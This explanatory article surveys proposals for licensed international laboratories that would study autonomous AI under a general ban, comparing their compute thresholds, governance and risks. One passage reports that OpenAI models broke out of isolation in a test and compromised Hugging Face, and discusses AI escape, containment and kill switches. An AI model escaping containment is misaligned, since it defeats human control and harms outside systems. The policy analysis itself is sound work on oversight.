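# Licensed secure facilities for studying autonomous AI under a general ban

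## What would a ban on autonomous AI forbid, and why license exceptions to it?

A licensed secure facility for AI research is a laboratory permitted to do, under supervision, work that the law forbids everywhere else. The idea comes from proposals for a general ban on highly capable autonomous AI. Under such a ban, no company, university or army could build the forbidden systems, and inspectors would check the world's large data centres to enforce this. At one or a few licensed sites, however, accredited researchers would train and test those systems in guarded buildings, on computers without an internet connection, while inspectors from several countries watched. One scheme, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), would have a single such laboratory serve the whole world. As of early December 2026, no such ban or facility exists, so the arguments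 rest on draft proposals and on analogies with other dangerous research.

### The basic terms

An autonomous AI system, or agent, pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent, but the model behind it can become one if someone runs it in software that lets it act, look at the result and act again.

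Developers train such a model rather than writing it line by line. An automated process runs data through the model and gradually adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs improve. A model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Scher and colleagues add that no one can say with certainty why a model made a given choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. The weights are stored as a file, so a thief who copies the file has the model.

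The standard unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a 4 followed by 24 zeros) to train, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Training with more FLOP has generally produced more capable models. Better methods help too, and improvements that reach the same capability with less computation are called algorithmic progress.

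MIRI wants a ban mainly because alignment research, the work of making AI do what its makers intend, is immature. Scher and colleagues think today's training methods are prone to produce agents whose goals differ from humanity's. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Such answers show how worried specialists are, but nobody can check beforehand whether they are accurate.

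### Capability, autonomy or training scale

The most natural thing to forbid is the dangerous ability itself. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence strictly, as AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill the two American lawmakers introduced in September 2026, defines it more broadly. It includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any AI able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead requires that the AI exceed human performance across most domains. A system about as good as a competent professional at nearly everything would meet the summary's definition but not the press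 release's.

A law about capability also has a timing problem, because regulators learn what a system can do by testing it, and by then it exists. Sanders and Casar try to avoid this by banning warning signs as well. As Del Schlangen explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), their bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six "precursor" characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Schlangen objects that the sponsors themselves describe current models as able to automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI already in use.

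This reading of the words looks right, though it is less embarrassing for the sponsors than Schlangen suggests, because Casar presented the bill as an immediate halt to AI that develops new AI. The word "greatly" is a harder problem. The bill attaches no number to it, and a developer could not tell before training whether a new model would meet the threshold.

Another possible criterion is autonomy. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, sorts systems by autonomy, generality and capability. He would ban systems that combine all three and leave the rest legal as "Tool AI". A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but has little generality or capability. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is extremely capable in one narrow field. Systems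 with two of the features would need considerable care, and Aguirre would require a guarantee for tools that act on their own, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. He expects Tool AI to provide almost everything people want from AI.

This is a persuasive account of where the danger lies, but an inspector would have difficulty applying it. Autonomy comes in degrees, and a capable chatbot becomes an agent when someone adds the right software, so a ban on autonomy alone would mean watching what people do with every capable model on every machine that can run one.

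Most drafters therefore fall back on training scale, which is only a proxy for danger but can be checked by outsiders. The FLOP in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the Sanders–Casar bill would pause development above 10²⁵ FLOP until a federal safety review is working. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, would need more than 300 years to reach that level. Ten thousand of them would need under two weeks at peak speed, and somewhat longer in practice. Breaking such a limit within a useful time therefore requires thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues base their verification scheme on this requirement, because the chips are expensive, come from a concentrated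 supply chain, and draw a conspicuous amount of power when housed together in large numbers.

Such a rule is a compute ceiling. Its weakness is that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, as Scher and colleagues admit. They err on the low side, with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP that many 2025 models already exceeded. Better algorithms get more out of the same computation each year, so a ceiling that was cautious when signed may be lax five years later. The MIRI draft therefore also prohibits research into better AI algorithms and research that would undermine verification.

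Adding a restriction on research to a compute ceiling matters a great deal for licensed facilities. The ceiling alone stops a few very large projects and leaves most scientists unaffected, but the restriction limits the questions scientists may study. Although Scher and colleagues want it to be narrow, studying how powerful agents work overlaps with studying how to build them. An exemption for safety work might have to cover both prohibitions.

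### A ban with an exit condition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the best-known call for a prohibition, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that day. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the current web version of the institute's announcement, reproduces the one-sentence text. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, a slightly lower bar than MIRI's. In a poll the institute commissioned for the occasion, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

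More than 50,000 people signed the statement, among them five Nobel laureates, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The newsletter also reports the main objection, made by Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, that the statement has no details on how a moratorium would work and that working them out would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a show of consensus gets people to work on the details. Ball is right that details are missing, since the statement names no body to decide when scientists agree and no test for that body to apply.

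The text does allow for the ban to end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The simplest argument for licensed facilities is that if a ban ends only when somebody has shown that superintelligence can be safe, somebody has to do the work that shows it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, foresee a worldwide halt that lasts until the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume without catastrophe. They think reaching this point might take decades of dedicated research, which would be hard to do if no one were allowed to work with the systems being studied.

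The main argument for licensing exceptions, that research must be finished before the ban can end, applies only if the ban is temporary. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which only a new act of Congress could undo. Other reasons for an exception might still apply to a permanent ban. For example, a government may want to understand what a violator could build.

Researchers disagree about whether the safety work needs forbidden systems. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, which suggests that weaker models cannot substitute for stronger ones in this research. Aguirre hopes to rely on mathematical proofs about what a program can and cannot do, a technique that so far works for short programs and simple properties.

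### Escape, leak and breakout

A laboratory that holds banned AI systems creates dangers of its own. Distinguishing them is useful because a safeguard against one may not work against another.

An AI system escapes when it acts outside the environment meant to confine it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's models did this in a test the company disclosed in July 2026, when they broke out of isolation and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An escape can happen without any human intending it, so preventing one requires containment that holds against the AI system itself.

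Weights, methods or results can leak when someone steals them, publishes them, makes a mistake or changes employer. Barnett and Scher rightly treat the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate problems. Someone who steals weights gets one finished model and still needs hardware to run it. A researcher can carry a method out in their head, and once it is out, it reduces the computation everyone needs for a given capability. A discovery made in the sealed laboratory could therefore bring dangerous systems within reach of people who stay under the legal limit on training compute.

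The remaining danger comes from the government that hosts the facility, or that has staff in it. Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time a state would need to build the forbidden system after it starts to cheat or leaves the ban. Barnett and Scher list its components as open questions, asking how long a given country would take to make AI chips at home, build a data centre, or reach a particular level of capability. As an illustration, a state outside the programme might need eighteen months to collect chips, six to assemble a competent team and another six to train a model, which gives other members thirty months to notice and react. A host that already has the chips and the team would need only six. Guards and disconnected cables don't solve this problem, because the host's own ministry may control both.

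Such a head start matters more the closer the rivals are. Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the leading states are that close, a facility that saves one of them half a year is a serious concern for the others.

### The state of law and politics in December 2026

In early December 2026 no government had a ban of this kind in force, and no treaty contained one. The Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, was still in committee when Landes described it in November, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless it passes first. Its supporters will have more allies in that Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56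 to 44 in the Senate after the November elections, though they think it unclear what the new majority will do about AI. Both majorities are well short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto. President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is his preferred name for AI).

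*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other American bills that go less far: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Under these bills, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before it releases an advanced model. Under a general ban, a licence would instead be permission to build an autonomous AI at all, and almost nobody would get one.

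Existing arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on internal and external safety auditors. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors.

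The closest governments have come to negotiating a ban on autonomy is in talks about weapons, which more than 120 countries attended in Geneva in November 2026. Nearly 100 pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), but the United States, Israel and Russia objected. The forum needs unanimity, so the delegates gave themselves two more years. Scher and colleagues propose avoiding such deadlock by giving decisions to a council that starts with only two members, the United States and China.

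The United States and China did agree in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. By mid-November the channel was not yet operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met that month, they reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes it. Shortly before they met, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

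## What kinds of licensed facility have been proposed?

### The atomic plan of 1946

The oldest detailed plan for an international body with a monopoly on dangerous research concerned the atomic bomb. Early in 1946 the US government asked a small board of consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, chaired the board. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, supplied many of its ideas. The board's report is named after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state who oversaw the work.

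The consultants proposed dividing nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would control all the dangerous ones, including uranium mining, the production of bomb material and research on explosives. Countries could do the safe ones, such as making radioactive isotopes for hospitals, under licence. The consultants rejected a ban on bombs enforced by inspection, because reactors and enrichment plants serve both peaceful and military purposes, and inspectors would have had to guess the intentions of every country that ran one. Under the proposal, anyone other than the Authority who ran an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever reason they gave, which would make inspection much easier.

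The authority would study explosives so that it knew the latest ways to make a bomb and could recognise signs that someone was making one. The consultants also wanted to spread its plants over several countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would immediately alarm the others, which could then use the plants on theirs. The plan tried to keep breakout time long and roughly equal for all countries.

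Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, kept the authority and added conditions. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted to outlaw the weapons and destroy the existing ones before discussing controls. It also refused to surrender its veto or to let foreigners own and inspect its nuclear industry. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

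Stalin had a crash programme to build an atomic bomb under way in 1946, and he may well have refused any version of the plan. Still, the dispute over which steps should come first would probably recur with AI. The leading country would have to stop its companies before a shared laboratory had produced anything, and the countries behind it would suspect that the ban was meant to preserve its lead.

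### MAGIC, a single legal laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the closest AI counterpart to the Atomic Development Authority. One international facility would have the sole right to train AI above a set scale, for which they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, and member states would outlaw such training everywhere else. They favor a monopoly because a model may gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, so auditing the finished model would be too late. Someone has to monitor each run as it happens and be able to abort it, which they think is feasible only in one central place.

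The ban has two levels. Above a lower "Frontier Threshold", national authorities would require reports and regular audits. Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", training would be illegal by default. Governments would require cloud-computing companies to block any training run over the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues think this requires no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track how much computation their customers use. That was optimistic even in 2023, since Google trains its models in its own data centres and would have to report on itself. For the longer term, they also propose a register of advanced chips, and export controls against states that refuse to join or break the rules.

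MAGIC's researchers would start with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant roughly the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship. Before building anything bigger, they would look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits, until they had a system that matched existing models and was provably safe. They would expand its capabilities only after that, and slowly. If they could not prove safety, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

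Hausenloy and colleagues expect the benefits to arrive in a similar order, starting with narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and medical advances made with them. General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC's systems proved safe enough, and member states would share the economic gains. These shared benefits are the main reason a country with no AI industry would have to join.

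"Provably safe" is a very demanding condition, because no existing proof technique can handle a model of GPT-4's size. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, the revised version of a paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, concedes that experts do not know how to show affirmatively that an advanced system is safe. Taken literally, MAGIC's rule could keep the laboratory at its first step for many years. People who support the ban for its own sake might be content with that, but governments that joined in the hope of cures and economic growth would probably press for a looser standard.

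Miotti also gives MAGIC more power than the original proposal did. It would set the compute limits, certify the national regulators who supervise companies just below the ban, and maintain a "kill switch", a tested procedure for halting a training run or withdrawing a model in an emergency. It could build powerful AI once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. The people with the most to gain from permission to build would therefore help decide whether the evidence was good enough. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion first.

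The legal basis for the laboratory is also incomplete. The draft treaty in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would prohibit all civilian and military AI above 10²⁴ FLOP. States would also negotiate the creation of an agency to research "highly powerful" AI and learn how to control it. The agency could lift the cap if it obtained compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. However, the articles on the prohibition and the agency contain no exemption that would let the agency itself train the systems it is supposed to study.

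Under Miotti's timetable, most of the major AI powers would have signed within a year of the 2023 summit, but none has signed. By June 2026 Miotti, who founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI, was arguing in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

### What MAGIC's designers concede

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their design, some of which apply to every proposal of this kind. They accept that MAGIC would have to keep lowering its threshold as algorithms improve. They also expect a "safety tax", meaning that safer designs will probably be less capable and less commercially attractive, so unsafe ones would win wherever competition continued. There was little empirical evidence that the safer designs work, and they argue from theoretical possibility.

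A more worrying concession is that safety research could produce dangerous methods even when it goes as planned. One way to make a system safer is to get the same ability from a smaller opaque model, which leaves less of the system that nobody understands. Anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest model available and get a much more powerful system. MAGIC would therefore have to vet its safety results before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

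They also admit that one central laboratory may be slow, since many groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. As an alternative, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would somewhat weaken security and control. Inclusion also conflicts with secrecy, so they would invite every country to join the moratorium but admit only carefully selected researchers to the laboratory.

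They have much less to offer on politics. They explicitly leave aside whether governments would agree, and cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, as an encouraging precedent. That comparison is weak because chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Narrow AI would replace some of what general AI promises, but defence ministries are unlikely to see a protein-folding program as a substitute for a superintelligent strategist.

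### Laboratories inside a larger treaty system

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, would begin with national laws meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would follow, to keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws. They would include a research body called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). In the last phase, scientists would develop ways to measure intelligence and to engineer systems that are safe by design, as a foundation for powerful AI under human control.

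Besides limiting scale, the plan forbids any AI from improving another AI. This rule applies to "found" systems, which developers train rather than write. Nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is trained this way. To study how AI systems could automate AI research, GUARD will need an exemption from this rule as well as from any limit on compute.

Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, which is slower than most published estimates for recent years. After 20 years the requirement would have fallen by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would then take about 10¹⁸, which a single chip at 10¹⁵ operations a second could finish in about 17 minutes. Progress is unlikely to stay that regular, but a compute limit alone would clearly not last 20 years.

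Bilge had earlier drafted a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, the treaty would create an international commission and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Only the laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and it would research safety and the alignment problem. Nobody, including the laboratory, could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

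This second limit is the treaty's most useful contribution. MAGIC could in principle grow indefinitely, whereas the joint laboratory's largest permitted training run would be 250 times its smallest. DeepSeek-R1 falls within that range, and GPT-4, at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates, falls just under the top. Outsiders could therefore know roughly how capable a system the laboratory, or a government that seized it, could build. The drawback is that the laboratory might never encounter the worst alignment problems if, as Scher and colleagues expect, they appear only in more capable systems. Better algorithms would allow more capable systems under the same limit, which would weaken this objection but also make the limit less protective.

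The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* asks governments for a similar package, with compute thresholds that fall as algorithms improve, a "CERN for AI Safety" and a commission to monitor compliance. It also asks for "safe APIs", which would let people use approved models without holding the weights. This access would give countries a reason to comply, since they could use good AI without racing to build their own.

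Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, sort AI by risk in their *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a licence under common safety standards. Developers could build and run very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory, whereas MAGIC would eventually release its products to member states. Systems that pose an extreme risk to humanity would stay prohibited until sufficient safety measures existed.

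The CIGI design also separates jobs that MAGIC combines. A council would take the political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, an adjudicator would settle disputes, and the laboratory would do the research. This separation looks like a clear improvement. Sorting by risk is harder to defend, because it has the same timing problem as any rule about capability.

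After their review, Scholefield and colleagues do not recommend a joint laboratory. They chose measures that governments could start on immediately, and would let companies keep developing large models under an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI. The network could pause work if the risks were unacceptable. Yet they quote the British institute's warning that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, which is a serious problem for a scheme that depends on testing.

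### The many meanings of "CERN for AI"

Advocates of very different projects use the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory where many countries share machines that few could afford alone. Miotti calls MAGIC a "CERN for AI", although MAGIC would keep much of its work secret and CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, uses the phrase differently in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He means a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, in which many countries and companies would pool their resources to develop AI. It would aim to ensure that the technology is designed securely, safely and in the global interest. His definition doesn't depend on a ban. The project's purpose is to build advanced AI, and security research would be part of the work, as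 it is at any responsible developer.

Other pooled projects have narrower memberships. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between governments and companies, led by the United States and open to its allies, alongside an inspection agency and a non-proliferation treaty modelled on the nuclear ones. He argues that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. The main incentive to take part would be access to advanced chips. He admits that building these institutions could take years or decades.

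The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is meant for "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China that could pool their money, data and computers to train their own frontier models. As evidence that the talent exists, it reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than those two. That figure includes people who left those countries long ago, such as a Canadian who has spent 20 years in California. More importantly for a ban, such a coalition would add another competitor at the frontier. Its members would join to catch up, and would have little reason to accept a rule requiring them to stop.

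Chatham House, a British think tank, has suggested that a CERN for AI might arrange for researchers to use models that companies have already built. Researchers could then compare the safety, bias and robustness of different models in ways that no single company could. This is the most modest proposal and would need no exemption from a ban. Under a ban, however, the facility would soon run out of new models to test unless a licensed laboratory was making them.

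### Several sites and a mutual off-switch

*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* (2026) proposes a Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which starts from the problem that a facility's host may be untrustworthy. The strategy extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states deter one another from trying to dominate through AI by being ready to sabotage a rival's project. It adds a permanent institution, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), which would hold most of the world's frontier computing power in a small number of secure facilities and coordinate safe development there. The IOCCR's early decision-making would follow that of the European Coal and Steel Community, the 1950s body that put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority.

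Outside these sites, the organisation and individual states would watch for AI above agreed thresholds, which they would adjust over time. They could stop people from building or running such a system. This goes further than a training limit because it also covers models that someone has stolen or trained in secret.

The strategy is distinctive because both the IOCCR and states could halt work. The IOCCR could cut off access to the computers and models it controls, and states would have means ranging from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. This is meant to prevent tyranny by anyone, including the IOCCR itself, which would otherwise control most of the computing power that matters.

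This addresses the host problem better than a promise of neutrality, such as Hausenloy and colleagues' suggestion of a site in Singapore, but it creates new risks. A state that mistakes a routine experiment for a breakout might attack a site where scientists from a dozen countries work, and a state that has fallen behind might use the off-switch to delay research it dislikes. The IOCCR would need a definition of an emergency that its members would trust during a crisis.

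### Waiting until the ban ends

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets up no standing laboratory for advanced AI. Any joint project to build superintelligence would start only as the ban was lifted. Until then, researchers could study only weaker models and theory.

The version of the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, allows exceptions. Under its Article IV, an international agency could authorise specific "carveouts" by a two-thirds vote of its Executive Council. The examples include safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and a carveout could also cover runs above the draft's ceiling, under the agency's oversight. A carveout permits an activity wherever it takes place and gives no building a general right to do forbidden work. If the council begins with only the United States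 and China, as Scher and colleagues propose, either could block any carveout because the vote would need both.

Critics of the draft treaty complain that it has no exit plan. One commenter on *New report*, the draft's announcement on the online forum LessWrong, disagrees because the treaty creates a council that can decide how to change the rules. That is true, but to plan an exit the council would also need evidence about the systems in question, and the draft doesn't create a place where people could gather it. The same commenter responds to the worry that a 30-year pause might end in a dangerously fast burst of development, arguing that whoever can choose a slow pace today could also choose one after the pause. This holds only if the institutions that imposed the pause are still strong when it ends.

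Waiting to build a laboratory avoids the risk that it will leak, let an AI system escape, or give its host a head start.

### Three types, and two purposes

The proposals that include a ban fall into three types. A monopoly puts all the otherwise banned work in one institution. A network divides it among a few approved sites, which allows rival scientific approaches and prevents any one host from holding everything, but gives thieves more targets. A deferred project postpones the work until the ban ends. Some proposals combine features, and MAGIC would become a network under an alternative its designers proposed.

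Only a network of laboratories would involve licensing in the everyday sense, where several applicants meet a standard and receive permission. MAGIC would not need to apply for a licence, because the treaty that created it would also authorise it. However, the network is the least detailed type, as Hausenloy and colleagues describe it in only a couple of sentences and do not explain how a laboratory would qualify.

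| Proposal | Who would run it | What it may build | What the rules forbid outside | What ends the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority, 1946 (monopoly with dispersed plants) | An international authority | Bomb material; explosives for research | All dangerous nuclear work | Nothing; its designers meant it to last |
| MAGIC (single monopoly) | Member states, by treaty | Advanced AI, in steps, after proof of safety | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Compelling evidence that people can build advanced AI safely |
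| GUARD, in *A Narrow Path* (monopoly that follows a ban) | An international research body | Foundations for AI under human control | Superintelligence, and AI that improves AI | A planned transition after about 20 years |
| TAISC joint laboratory (single monopoly) | An international commission's laboratory | Models from 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Training above 10²³ FLOP | The upper limit is unconditional |
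| CIGI joint laboratory (single monopoly) | A laboratory under a treaty council | Very high-risk AI, which stays inside | Very high-risk and extreme-risk AI | Extreme-risk work may start once safety measures suffice |
| IOCCR (network) | An international organisation, with states able to intervene | AI developed within its secure sites | AI above adjustable thresholds | Members can halt work or move the thresholds |
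| Scher and colleagues' draft (deferred project) | An agency led at first by the United States and China | Approved exceptions only | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research on better algorithms | A judgement that development can proceed without the risks |
| Brundage's CERN for AI (pooled project, no ban) | Countries and companies together | Advanced civilian AI | Nothing | There is no ban to end |

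The facilities in the table differ in purpose. The TAISC laboratory comes closest to a pure safety institute, since its work stops at a fixed scale and its mandate includes alignment. The pooled projects proposed by Brundage, Belfield and the Oxford blueprint are meant to build advanced AI, with safety as one of their promised qualities. MAGIC would begin as a safety laboratory and, if all goes well, become the world's only producer of general-purpose AI, with an economic value that Hausenloy and colleagues expect to be enormous. The governments funding it would have an interest in reaching that second stage, and they would also help decide when it could begin.

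## Which experiments would be allowed, and up to what scale?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules so far on what researchers could do under a ban, though it creates no standing laboratory. Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need advance permission and must work under monitoring. Training beyond 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal. Post-training, the further training of a finished model, is capped at 10²³ FLOP, and any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.

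The lowest threshold is tied to hardware. The most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility is sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s need roughly a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hobbyist is unlikely to break the rules by accident, and someone cheating with a legal number of chips would need a long time. But the same chips would reach 10²³ in about ten weeks, so a small hidden group could fairly easily break the limit on post-training, which alters existing models.

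Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so anyone repeating that run would need approval. DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, at 5 × 10²⁴, are over the ceiling. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts about 30 above 10²⁵, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using these models, partly because developers have published the weights of many of them, which nobody can undo. So at least at first, the most capable systems available for study would be models trained before the ban.

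### Getting permission

To train a model between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in the version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead treats 30 days of silence as approval, though the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. An academic with a small project would probably prefer that to a rule that lets either of two rival governments stop an experiment.

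Runs in this band may use only techniques on an approved list. The list helps inspectors catch forbidden research, since an unfamiliar method in the training code would be evidence that someone had been developing new ones. It would also restrict safety researchers. They could freely test a new method of honesty training on a tiny model, but would have to get it onto the list before trying it on anything larger. The technical body can add techniques, subject to a veto by either government, but the draft has no criteria for judging a method that nobody has yet tried at scale.

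In this draft, the technical body would grant exemptions for medicine or safety evaluations, again subject to veto. Medicine may seldom need one. According to Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, the protein model AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, well below 10²² FLOP. Safety research needs exemptions much more, but the head of the technical body must first deem the activity safe, which is hard to certify when the purpose of an experiment is to find out whether a system is dangerous.

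Besides the limits on scale, Article VIII of the draft restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, training spread across many sites to avoid monitoring, and better AI chips. A division of the technical body would class each activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled Research and open it to review. Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish Banned Research. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

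Scher and colleagues let the division decide which experiments to allow, and their list does not mention alignment research. Alignment research would be hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to favour the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it later helped turn raw language models into products like ChatGPT. A committee in 2017 could reasonably have classified it as either kind of research.

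The draft's closest equivalent to a licensed facility is the technical body's own testing programme, under Article XIII. Its officials could require tests of any model that a developer had declared, and would run them at their own sites or on monitored chips. Governments might receive a summary, but could not access models others had trained without the owner's consent. The tests are mainly meant to show what a given amount of computation can now produce, so that the treaty's thresholds can be adjusted. Officials could also check whether training data was preparing a model for a dangerous task, such as automating AI research. However, they could test only what developers chose to build, and the article gives them no power to build a model themselves to answer a question.

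### The ceilings in other drafts

Aguirre would set the ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than anyone had used when he wrote in March 2025. Developers would have to report runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. He intends the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and would rely on liability law and licences to manage systems below it.

Aguirre's total for a model also includes the computation used for data preparation, fine-tuning and training any larger model that produced its training data. However, it excludes trial models that people discard on their own judgement, so a developer could use far more computation than the cap while searching for a good training recipe. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limits per run and has no explicit rule for adding runs together, so several post-training runs, each just under 10²³, might technically comply.

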